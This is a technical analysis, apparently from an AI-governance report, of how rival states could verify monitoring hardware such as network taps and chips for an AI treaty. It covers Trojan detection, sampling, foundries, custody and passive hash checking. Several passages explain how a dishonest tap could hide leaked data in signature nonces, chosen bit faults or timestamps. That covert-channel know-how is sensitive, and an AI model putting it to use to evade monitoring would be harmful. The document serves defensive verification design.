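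It was unclear whether the three misses were due to poor images or to the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They combined 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then identified each cell by the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method found all 24 replaced cells.

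| Generation | Cells | Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The many false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright spots that the software misclassified as vias. The older method did well on that chip, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together.

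The perfect score is less reassuring than it looks because the red team chose its replacements at random, whereas a real adversary would choose cells that look like the originals. In all four cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that look identical or nearly identical from the back of the chip. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs that their method could not tell apart at all. A few such swaps were enough to disable the access controls in a processor design that they did not manufacture. They expect the problem to get worse in newer generations of chips, where cells look more alike, so better microscopes alone will not solve it.

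Designers can make such swaps visible by leaving the look-alike cells out of the design. Any swapped-in cell then looks different from the one that belongs there, so inspectors can see it. For the 28-nanometre processor, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues assume the designer is honest, but two rival states could write the exclusion into their agreement, and each could check the layout file for banned cells.

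Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that an attacker has no room to insert a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) describes an exercise in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, strengthened layouts against a red team of three experts. The organisers concluded that better defences were urgently needed.

Some alterations add no visible circuitry, but Sugawara and others showed in 2014 that a special form of electron microscopy can reveal them. Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying this to a whole chip would be costly and difficult. They also assume the attacker can only swap cells, arguing that no practical defence exists against a factory that can do anything. That is a considerable restriction when the factory may belong to a rival state.

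### Can AI speed up the inspection?

Images of the lowest layer do not show the wiring above it, which an attacker could also change. Wiring is harder to read automatically because it looks different from chip to chip and even between layers of the same chip. Laboratories have usually had to label some images by hand and retrain their software for each new chip.

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to this task. The researchers used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips and trained the model to avoid errors that matter electrically, such as joining two separate wires. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on new images of those chips, compared with 4.44% for the best earlier method the researchers could reproduce. On the seven chips left out of training, the rates were 5.53% and 22.25%. A final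 version trained on all 14 chips had an error rate of 0.62%.

This is a large improvement, but if the rate applies to each wire, a chip with a million wires would still produce about 6,000 errors. Inspectors who have the layout can check each error against it and dismiss the false alarms, but those who have to reconstruct an unknown circuit have nothing to check against. Faster software also does not shorten the laboratory work of preparing and photographing a whole chip, which can take weeks to months.

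More training images would help, but for legal reasons laboratories rarely publish them. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) considers a workaround in which several laboratories train a shared model without handing over their images.

Public research is also well behind the chip industry. In the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, most papers that name a manufacturing generation deal with 180 to 28 nanometres, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover the three-dimensional transistors that followed around 2012, and none cover the newest type, introduced around 2022. The survey concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current generations. Intelligence agencies may be further ahead, but a state could hardly ask its rival to rely on secret methods. The survey team could also reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30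 papers that released data or software.

### Does the firmware match what both sides approved?

A chip with the right circuits can still run the wrong firmware. In firmware attestation, the chip hashes its firmware, signs the hash with a secret key and sends it to the inspector, who compares it with the hash of the approved version. But firmware on the chip computes the hash, so a malicious version could report the approved hash instead of its own. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the first code to run. If that code is genuine, it can check the next piece, which can check the one after it.

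Manufacturers often fix this first code permanently in the chip. Inspectors can then examine it along with the rest of the hardware, but nobody can repair a flaw found later.

Someone could also swap the firmware between checks. Baker and colleagues propose a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could send queries at random times and require an answer before anyone could restore the approved version. A tap built only from fixed circuits could avoid the problem because it would have no firmware to replace.

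### How many devices must inspectors destroy?

Because delayering destroys a chip, inspectors can never use it on the device they intend to install. They have to choose samples at random, as in the warhead projects, and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose B delivers N taps, of which k are altered, and A destroys n of them. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n taps from N, and C(N − k, n) of these include no altered tap. The chance that A picks at least one altered tap is therefore:

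1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

When A destroys 100 of 1,000 taps, it has a 96% chance of picking at least one altered tap if 30 are altered, a 65% chance if ten are, and a 10% chance if only one is. With a single altered tap, the chance is n/N, the share of taps destroyed, so A would have to destroy 950 taps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling therefore works well against widespread tampering. If someone alters the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, every chip will carry the change, so a single sample will contain it. Sampling works badly against one altered device, which may be all an attacker needs, since a single leaking tap on the right cable could eventually give away an AI model. The two states could reduce this danger by drawing lots to decide which tap goes on which cable. They would also have to control custody of the remaining taps so that nobody could swap them after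 the sampling.

The formula also holds only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognises only half, as Puschner and colleagues did with replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the 65% falls to about 40% and the 10% to 5%. If it cannot recognise the alteration, A could destroy the entire delivery without learning whether any chip had been altered.

Inspection involves a similar trade-off between speed and coverage. Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory could save time by stripping several copies of a chip to different depths and scanning them all at once. This would reveal a change made to every copy, but if only one copy had been altered, the laboratory would see just one of its layers and could miss the change.

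Imaging that left the chip intact would remove the need for sampling, because inspectors could examine the device they were about to install. X-ray methods can already produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that these methods require a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is simpler but shows less detail.

### Which chips can inspectors check?

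The best candidate for inspection is a small, fixed-function chip made with 28-nanometre or older technology. Both states could formally verify its design, ban look-alike cells, leave out firmware and compare random samples with the layout. Each step looks feasible, although none of the experiments applied all of them to one device.

The part of a tap that computes hashes could plausibly be such a chip. The rest of the tap is harder to inspect. At data-centre speeds, the receiver that turns light into bits contains a complex signal processor, and a Trojan there could alter the traffic before the tap hashed it. The evaluation environment would be even harder to inspect, because it may have to run AI models, which would require AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the computing in an AI data centre.

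Inspectors cannot yet check an AI accelerator in this way. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph slightly less than one square millimetre of one layer of their 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of an H100, whose features are much finer. Using many microscopes in parallel could shorten this, but it would be very expensive.

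Even if inspectors had perfect images of a chip, its design would be an obstacle. It is a trade secret, far too large for current methods of formal verification, and written by a company that at least one of the two states would not trust. Leading chipmakers also make many honest mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor could pass for one. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, the owner might have to replace the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s. These difficulties are the main reason Baker and colleagues consider putting the monitoring into separate, simpler devices.

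## Can control of manufacture and custody make a chip acceptable to both sides?

Inspectors can dismantle only a sample of chips, and the ones they dismantle never go into service. A state can partly make up for this by controlling who designs, makes and handles a chip from the start. Many states already do this for their own military electronics, but doing it jointly with a rival is much harder.

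If only B trusts the supply chain, B can be confident that nobody working for A altered the network tap before it reached A's building, but A cannot be confident that B hid nothing inside. The more tightly B controls its factory, the more easily it could add a hidden function undetected. A would need to be able to watch the supply chain too.

### Trusted foundries

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2003 US Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Department of Defense (DoD) and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry Program the next year, with IBM as the only supplier.

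The programme vets people and processes more than finished chips. Suppliers must obtain security clearances for their sites and staff, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from its audit office. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which runs the programme, accredits firms for every stage from design and mask-making to packaging and testing. The requirements in DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* include keeping a chain of custody, preventing tampering and protecting the chips from reverse engineering. Protection against reverse engineering would be a problem under a treaty, because a rival would have to study the chip closely before accepting it.

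The rule applies to chips custom-made for military use. It does not require a trusted supplier for FPGAs or other off-the-shelf parts, according to Pentagon slides published by NDIA (2017), a defence industry association.

By August 2014 the programme had 64 accredited suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge chips the Pentagon needed. IBM then sold its factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates. The US government approved the sale and moved the contract to the company's American branch. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up developing chips below 12 nanometres, and the programme could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced ones.

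Trusted access is expensive. Mak estimated that a leading-edge factory costs several billion dollars to build and possibly several billion more each year to run. The Pentagon's orders are too small to support one, so it pays commercial firms for access. In 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract for chips of 12 nanometres and larger, worth $3.1 billion according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. In 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion for a "Secure Enclave" to supply more advanced chips.

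American policy has since come to rely less on accreditation alone. In June 2025, DoD (2025) instructed DMEA to set criteria for "evidence-based assurance", which Blessing describes as a way to manage risk, particularly when no trusted supplier is available. The NSA now sets three levels of assurance, based on a component's importance and the damage its failure would do to the country. Its early guidance covered FPGAs, and it added reports on custom chips on 25 August 2026 (NSA, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*). The new reports sort the threats to a custom chip into 18 categories, including compromised design software and design blocks bought from outside firms (Intelligence Community News, *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*).

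This record is fairly encouraging for a state that wants to protect its own taps. The foundries the Pentagon already uses could probably make the simple chips that a tap needs for hashing. Baker and colleagues mention the American programme as a possible source of chips that a verifier could trust. But the programme gives China no assurance, because the people who vouch for the chips hold American security clearances.

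### Chips that get their function after manufacture

A state without a trusted foundry can buy an FPGA and load its configuration at a secure site in its own country. The German firm infodas, an Airbus subsidiary, sells a network card built this way, which it announced in December 2024 in *Protection against cyber attacks*. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has approved the card for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET.

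The card is meant to counter a manufacturer that a government has pressured into adding hidden functions. In an ordinary card, such functions could, for example, copy confidential messages, obey a self-destruct command or take over the computer, according to infodas' slides, *SDoT Secure Network Card* (2026). infodas therefore has the circuit board made and assembled in Germany, writes all the source code there and loads the configuration itself. Outside experts evaluated the whole product. The FPGA runs no firmware, so there is none for an attacker to replace. The firm's product page, *SDoT Secure Network Card*, explains that the card also filters out commands aimed at other parts of the host computer and scrambles the data passing through it.

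This removes several opportunities for sabotage. As with any FPGA, the chip factory knows little about what to target. If infodas loads the configuration after the board is assembled, the assembly firm never handles it.

The FPGA's silicon is still a weak point. infodas says where it makes the board and loads the configuration, but doesn't specify where the silicon comes from. A general-purpose Trojan could sit in circuits that every user needs, such as those that load the configuration or handle the network link.

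NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) lists other threats to FPGAs, including counterfeit chips, swapped configuration files and altered design software. It recommends that the chip check a cryptographic signature every time it loads its configuration. This stops a simple swap of the configuration file, provided that the checking circuit has not been compromised. At its highest level of assurance, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) also considers an adversary who alters the manufacturer's own design software, or the FPGA family itself while it is being designed. Both threats would be realistic for a treaty between rivals.

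The card also shows that a device can satisfy several allies and still be useless between rivals. The BSI restricts its requirements for the card to people with a proven need to know, according to BSI's *Secure Network Card* (2016), so a rival could not read the standard that the card had to meet.

### Could two rivals share a supply chain?

Both states could watch the chips being made. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover oversee the manufacture and assembly of monitoring devices, in addition to scanning them. Observers would need to follow the masks, the silicon wafers and the packaged chips, because a substitution at any of these stages could undo the checks made at the others. They would also need to understand chipmaking, because an untrained guard can confirm that nobody opened a container of wafers but cannot tell whether a machine is following the agreed recipe. The factory's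 own engineers and the firms that supply its equipment and software could still interfere.

For advanced chips, trade secrets are probably the biggest obstacle. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia keep their lead partly through methods that joint monitoring could expose. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the firms and their home states, and see no way around it unless someone invents monitoring that does not reveal the secrets. Older factories have fewer secrets to protect, and a tap can use the chips they make.

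The small number of chips needed also makes supervision easier. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 1,300 chips of 50 square millimetres each, including any defective ones. If the hashing part of a tap fitted on such a chip, a single wafer might supply every tap an early agreement needed. The two states could then guard one batch for several weeks at an existing factory, instead of running a trusted foundry for decades. They would have to agree on the design first and store enough spares, because a second batch would need the same supervision. The tap's other chips, including its optical receivers, would also need a trusted source.

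A second option is to buy from a third country. A supplier outside both states might have less reason to sabotage the device and would lose business if it were caught doing so. But either rival could bribe its employees, threaten its government or tamper with the equipment it imports. An independent supplier is also hard to find, because the supply network for cutting-edge chips spans several countries and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States has accepted a foreign-owned supplier, GlobalFoundries, for sensitive chips, but the factory was on US soil, under US law and staffed by people the United States had cleared. A and B could not both have those advantages at the same factory.

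The states could instead agree on a design and each manufacture its own copies. Baker and colleagues recommend designs that are identical for all parties, open to inspection and as simple as possible, and Harack and colleagues would pay rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Separate manufacture is probably the easiest option to negotiate, since neither state has to open its factories. But the states can then check only whether the design is harmless. A cannot tell whether B's copy follows the design, because there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. An accidental flaw in the shared design would also appear in both states' devices. The main benefit of separate manufacture is that each state gets a copy it trusts and can use to check the other's (see "Can processors from rival states check each other's results?").

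### From the factory to the rack

Even a perfect chip has to travel. Suppose B makes a tap under A's supervision and ships it to A's data centre. Several people could interfere along the way:

| Stage | Who could interfere | What the two states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | B, the factory and its suppliers | Watch the work and dismantle random samples |
| Assembly and loading of keys | B, the assembly firm or an infiltrator working for A | Let B load its keys while A watches the hardware |
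| Shipping and customs | A, carriers and border officials | Seal the crate and send escorts from both states |
| Storage | A's staff, or B's staff during a visit | Use two seals and a camera that both states can check |
| Installation | Technicians from either state | Compare the device with earlier photographs and watch each other |
| Maintenance | Anyone allowed to open the rack | Require escorts, then inspect the device again |

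A seal is of little use if someone can forge it. Harack and colleagues mention a cheap way to make an object hard to copy by covering it with adhesive glitter and photographing it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that a forger would have to reproduce. If B photographs the tap in its own laboratory, its inspectors can compare the pattern with the photograph when they next see the tap. A match helps to identify the case, but does not show what was inside when B applied the glitter.

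Between visits, cameras can show someone approaching or opening a rack without revealing what the computers are doing. But a camera also contains chips and sends out data that someone could falsify or use to leak secrets, so it needs the same scrutiny as the tap, though its task is simpler. Escorts, long used in nuclear inspections, guard against an inspector tampering with the device or looking at things outside the agreement.

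Either side could swap a device after it has been approved. A could replace an approved tap with one that ignores a forbidden workload, and B could use a repair to install one that leaks. A visual check will miss the replacement if it has the right case, seal and serial number.

The tap can help prove its identity with a secret key. B sends it an unpredictable number every few seconds and the tap signs each one, which leaves little time for anyone to disconnect and alter it. Harack and colleagues call these checks liveness pings and stress that they work only if nobody has copied the key. If A had obtained the key during assembly, a replacement tap made by A could sign every number correctly. The pings also do not reassure A, since B could load the real key into a malicious tap.

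Spot checks make a long-lasting swap risky. If inspectors examine a randomly chosen tenth of the taps each month, a swapped tap has a 28% chance of going unexamined for a year (0.9^12). If they examine a fifth, the chance falls to 7%. An examination reveals the swap only if inspectors recognise the replacement and nobody has put the original back before they arrive. Spot checks would be much less likely to catch a state that needed the false tap for only one night, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras and pings.

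Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every AI chip frequently, because millions already exist. Custody is much more practical for taps at the edge of a data centre, where only a few optical fibres leave the building. But they warn that it is very hard to make seals and tamper-resistant cases that can stop a state with plenty of time and money, which is a good reason to combine them with cameras and visits.

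### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

The United States and China already accuse each other of selling compromised technology. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would help hackers.

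The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, so there is little reason to believe it had found a backdoor. Nvidia's denial was also hard to check, because the H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which is far too complex for inspectors to examine completely.

American politicians had given China some grounds for concern. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In the leading method, a chip replies to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. The bill would let the American government require a function that a chip's foreign buyer did not want, although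 that function would not give the server control of the chip.

The idea was still under debate in September 2026, when CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, assessed it in *Tracking AI Chips*. CSET concluded that location checks combined with physical inspections could produce leads on smuggled chips at a feasible but substantial cost, and warned that the checks had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. It recommended that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers. That arrangement might satisfy American regulators and chip firms but would hardly reassure China.

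Each government has also directly restricted the other's products. The United States stopped approving new equipment from the Chinese network suppliers Huawei and ZTE in November 2022. In May 2023, after a security review, China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for removing components made by adversaries by 2027. The American limits on AI chips of November 2026 have a different purpose, but they also push China towards its own suppliers.

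A monitoring device could easily cause a similar dispute. Either state could allege a backdoor whenever it wanted to delay an inspection, and the other could not quickly disprove it. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how to settle such claims, for instance by having both states dismantle a sealed spare from the same batch.

### Is a shared supply chain worth building?

The main argument for starting to develop shared hardware now is that it will take a long time. Harack and colleagues note that work on the equipment that helped verify the INF Treaty began years before the two sides signed it. If states wait for an AI agreement before they develop shared hardware, it may not be ready for use in that agreement. Shared hardware could also do more than a simple tap. If rivals could jointly verify the production of advanced chips without exposing trade secrets, they could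 build monitoring into the fastest AI processors and might not need separate devices.

The argument against prioritising control of manufacture is that passive observation may protect A at much lower cost. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists as a practical benefit that the two states would not need to set up an internationally trusted supply chain. It estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Spending billions of dollars on a shared foundry to protect such a small device would be hard to justify, especially since someone could still swap the device after it left the factory.

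But Cankaya's note still relies on supply-chain measures. It also assumes vetted suppliers, tamper-evident cases and cameras for the verifier, B, and open designs and the right to dismantle hardware for the prover, A. B still needs to know that A has not altered the tap, and A's ability to recompute the output does not show B that.

A shared supply chain for advanced AI chips therefore deserves low priority for now. It would be slow and expensive to build, and the companies involved have strong reasons to resist it. A jointly supervised batch of simple chips is a better investment. The two states could also rehearse custody procedures with ordinary network equipment before they agree on any treaty. How much more they should spend depends mainly on whether A can detect a misreporting tap by watching it from outside.

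## How can a state check a device it does not trust by watching its inputs and outputs?

If custody and inspection cannot convince A that B's network tap is harmless, A can watch the tap's input and output instead. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls this "watching the watchers". The check works only if A can predict every bit of the output.

### From a reply to a checked hash

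Suppose that the AI model in A's data centre answers a user's question. The answer leaves the building as a series of network packets, and the following happens:

1. The tap receives a copy of the packets, and A's own computers keep another.
2. The tap groups the packets into slices of an agreed length and hashes each slice.
3. It signs the hashes and sends them out through a single optical fibre.
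4. A splitter on that fibre sends part of the light to B and the rest to A.
5. A hashes the same slices from its own copy and compares the results with what came through the splitter.
6. Both states store the hashes and note when they arrived.

The tap hashes traffic in slices, without detecting where one reply ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each slice contains 150 packets, and two replies take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second, and the other 40 go into the next slice. A keeps a table of which packets went into which hash, so it can find the right data if B later asks about one of them.

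The team has so far tried the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Hashing should not be the obstacle to reaching that speed, since the team calculates that one mid-range FPGA could hash about 400 gigabits a second.

### Honest, leaking and faulty taps

In a toy example of what A would see, the traffic consists of three slices, "hello", "world" and "test". The table gives the first eight digits of each hash.

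| Slice | A's own result | Honest tap | Leaking tap | Faulty tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |
| world | 486ea462 | 486ea462 | c1f0937e | 486ea462 |
| test | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 |

The leaking tap has sent a piece of an encrypted secret in place of the second hash, but A knows that the slice was "world" and what its hash should be. The faulty tap has misread one bit, which turned "h" into "H".

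In both cases A sees only a mismatch. A can check whether a single wrong bit caused it by flipping each bit of the slice in turn and hashing the result. One of these hashes would match the faulty tap's output, but none would match the leaking tap's. However, a dishonest tap could send information by choosing which bit to get wrong. A slice of 100 packets of 200 bytes each has 160,000 bits, so the choice could carry about 17 bits of information (log₂ 160,000). Even a fault that only blocks a result can reveal one bit, as Cankaya's working draft points out for the evaluation environment. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two states agree on a rate of faults above which they investigate.

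A should check every hash, not just a sample. A hash is 256 bits long, the same length as a common type of encryption key. If A checked only one hash in a hundred, the tap could send B a key in place of a hash with a 99% chance of going undetected.

A also needs to check quickly, since a leaking tap could send megabytes of secrets every second. A could hold back each batch of hashes until it has finished the comparison. It could add this step to equipment that it already controls in the design, which forwards the hashes at regular intervals so that their timing carries no message.

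### Splitters, isolators and one-way links

Manufacturers make the simplest splitters by fusing the glass cores of two optical fibres. Some of the light in one core then leaks into the other, carrying the same signal. Another type is a small glass chip with etched paths for the light.

A splitter divides the light without amplifying it, so each copy is weaker than the original. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, as −10 log₁₀ *f*, where *f* is the fraction of light that enters a branch. An equal split weakens each branch by 3 decibels. A 90/10 split weakens the main branch by only 0.46 decibels but the other by 10. Existing links inside a data centre may not have enough light to spare for these losses, but engineers can design the hash link for splitting from the start.

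An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. Telecoms engineers commonly use isolators to protect lasers from reflections. On A's branch of the hash link, an isolator would stop A from shining light back into the fibre and interfering with the signal. On B's branch, it would stop B from sending instructions to the tap, such as which files to look for.

Isolators work only for certain wavelengths, so Cankaya proposes a stricter one-way link for sending B's requests into the evaluation environment. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. A can also use splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. The same arrangement would also work for the hash link.

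These parts are much easier to inspect than a silicon chip, because an inspector only has to show that a splitter is all glass. Glass is transparent, and a microscope is enough to examine the join. Inspectors can also replace a splitter with a spare and cut the original open in a laboratory. Random sampling is more reliable for splitters than for chips, because the laboratory has a good chance of recognising an altered one.

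Splitters usually come in a protective tube or cassette, which could still hide a small circuit, and isolators contain magnets and crystals as well as glass. Cankaya and colleagues argue that these parts are easy to inspect, but they report no experiment in which a red team hid something in one. Such a test would be cheap compared with tests on chips, and worth doing early.

### Who still has to trust what

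| Part | Does A have to trust it? | Does B have to trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| B's hashing chip | No, A recomputes its output | Yes |
| A's computer that rechecks the hashes | Yes | No |
| A's equipment that sends the hashes on | Yes | No, B's tap receives a copy of what it sends |
| Splitters and isolators | Yes, after inspection | Yes, after inspection |

Almost all the benefit goes to A, which no longer has to trust a chip made by its rival. B still relies on its own chip.

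### Testing the argument

The case for passive observation depends on five premises:

1. Known inputs fully determine the correct output.
2. A holds those inputs.
3. A watches every exit from the device.
4. The optical parts are only optical.
5. A's own equipment is sound.

If all five conditions hold, A will notice if the tap sends B anything other than correct hashes. The fourth depends on inspection and looks achievable for the reasons above. The other four need more work.

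**Is the output fully determined?** A hash is fully determined if the two states have fixed the hash function, the length of the slices and the order in which the tap sends the results. The tap could hide a message in the last few digits of a precise timestamp, because A cannot check them, so the working draft has both states record when the hashes arrive.

Signatures are a bigger problem. A can use the tap's public key to check that a signature is valid, but it cannot recompute the signature without the secret key. Many signature schemes also add a fresh random number each time, so one message can have many valid signatures. A dishonest tap could use an encrypted secret as the random number, and B could recover it because B knows the key. With common elliptic-curve schemes, the tap could hide up to 256 bits in each signature this way.

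Cankaya and colleagues describe a link that avoids this difficulty by carrying only hashes, but Cankaya's April research note requires the hashes to be signed. If the tap signed every hash, it could leak as much through the signatures as it could by faking the hashes. If it instead produced one signature a minute, covering all of that minute's hashes, it could leak at most 46 kilobytes a day. The states could also choose a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, which would let A check signatures as strictly as hashes.

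A needs exactly the same bits that the tap received. Computers normally discard the addresses and other labels attached to each packet, so either the tap must hash only the contents or A must store the labels too. If the traffic is encrypted when it reaches the tap, A must also keep the keys so that the evaluation environment can read the data later.

A needs the data only briefly to check for leaks, but must store them for as long as B may ask about them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million. They consider this estimate pessimistic, and it is still less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

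A needs to watch every output of the tap, not only the hash fibre. A tap that sits directly on the cable also passes the traffic on and could alter it, for instance to sabotage a model that A is training. A can detect this by placing splitters before and after the tap and comparing the two copies. The tap might also send radio signals or vary the power it draws. Cankaya lists powering the taps securely as an unsolved problem.

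**Is A's own equipment sound?** If B secretly compromised the computer A uses to recheck the hashes, B could make it ignore a leak. A can build the computer from its own chips, keep it off every network and use it for nothing else. A could also run two such computers from different suppliers. This would help with accidental faults too, because an error by A's computer would otherwise look like a leak by B's tap.

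### What a correct output does not show

A tap could produce correct hashes for a year, passing A's comparison every time, while also copying valuable files into hidden memory. The copying would do no harm as long as the device stayed in the building and every exit was watched. But if B took the tap home for repair or inspection, B would also get the files.

As with a barrier that has measured a warhead, A will not want a used tap to leave its country, even if B needs to check it for tampering. As a compromise, the two states could dismantle the tap together in A's country and destroy its memory there. A could also insist on a design with very little memory, but it would then have to inspect the chip to confirm this, and passive observation was meant to avoid that inspection.

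Observation also shows only how the tap has behaved so far, and a hardware Trojan can stay dormant until something triggers it, so A has to keep checking for as long as the tap is in place. If A checks each batch before releasing it, a late leak does no more damage than an early one.

Even a tap that works as intended could reveal secrets if its slices are short enough to guess. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often send them to the user one at a time. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable packet, B could identify the token by trying all 200,000.

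Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a slice must be to prevent someone from guessing its contents from its hash. A specialised chip might try 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, this would be enough to guess a sequence of about seven tokens (1,000⁷ = 10²¹). They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together, which would make the contents far too hard to guess.

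### What protects B's tap in A's building?

A could try to replace the tap, change its hashes or cut it off. B's main protection is the secret signing key it loads into the tap before delivery. The key protects B only while A has no copy of it, so B still needs seals, cameras and visits.

The working draft suggests that the tap protect a long series of hashes with one signature. The tap hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, called a Merkle root. Changing or removing any of the original hashes changes the root. One signature on the root can therefore cover 100,000 hashes, and B needs only 17 other hashes to check that a particular one is among them. If each new root also depends on all the earlier ones, A cannot drop part of the record without B noticing.

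B can also treat missing data as an alarm. If the tap sends an agreed number of hashes every second, even when the link is idle, B will notice if they stop. To stop the tap unnoticed, A would have to block its hashes while sending forged ones, then produce data matching the forgeries whenever B asked.

However, a power cut could also cause a gap, and a stray cosmic ray could cause a wrong hash. B can't excuse every fault, because A could then pass off cheating as an accident, but the agreement would soon collapse if B treated every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the two states to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate them. The draft also leaves open how a device could safely raise an alarm. If the tap detects that A's equipment has changed its hashes, it has to report this through that same equipment. The tap could stop signing, and B could treat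 the missing signatures as a warning.

Signatures do less to protect A from B. B loaded the key and may have kept a copy, which it could use to sign a hash that the tap never sent. B could then accuse A of failing to produce the matching data. A's record would show that the hash was false, but a third party would have to trust A's record. A could prevent this dispute by adding its own signature to each batch as it leaves the building and refusing to answer for any batch without one.

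A valid signature also does not show that the tap received the real traffic. A could move the tap to another cable or feed it harmless data, so the working draft calls for continuous monitoring of the cabling and the building's perimeter.

### How much depends on cryptography?

The hash function and the signature scheme must both withstand attack by a powerful state, which is now less safe to assume. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own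 systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most digital signatures now in use rely on one of these two methods. Hash functions such as SHA-256 work on different principles.

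The announcement therefore probably matters more for the tap's signatures than for its hashes. The new signature standards use hash functions from the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, so a serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected the standards too. That evidence is only indirect, because the companies have not said which algorithms they broke.

If someone could work out the tap's secret key from its public key, they could sign false hashes. A would have the most to gain, since the tap is in its building, but A would still have to get past the seals and cameras to replace the tap or intercept its fibre. Forged signatures would not alter the hashes B has already stored. A's check for leaks would still work, because A recomputes the hashes without using the tap's key.

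A broken hash function would be worse because it could let A create two slices with the same hash. A could then send the slice with forbidden data and later show the evaluation environment the harmless one. A controls much of the traffic, so it would have plenty of freedom to construct such a pair. To guard against this, the tap could hash each slice with both SHA-256 and SHA-3, so that A would need two slices that matched under both functions. This would double the volume of hashes but add little complexity.

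The states should also plan for replacing an algorithm. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA has urged operators of sensitive American systems to build in the ability to do this, known as crypto-agility. But a tap with fixed circuits and no firmware is the hardest kind to update, even though it is the easiest to inspect. The states could include two signature schemes from the start, or put the signing circuit in a separate module that they can replace under joint supervision.

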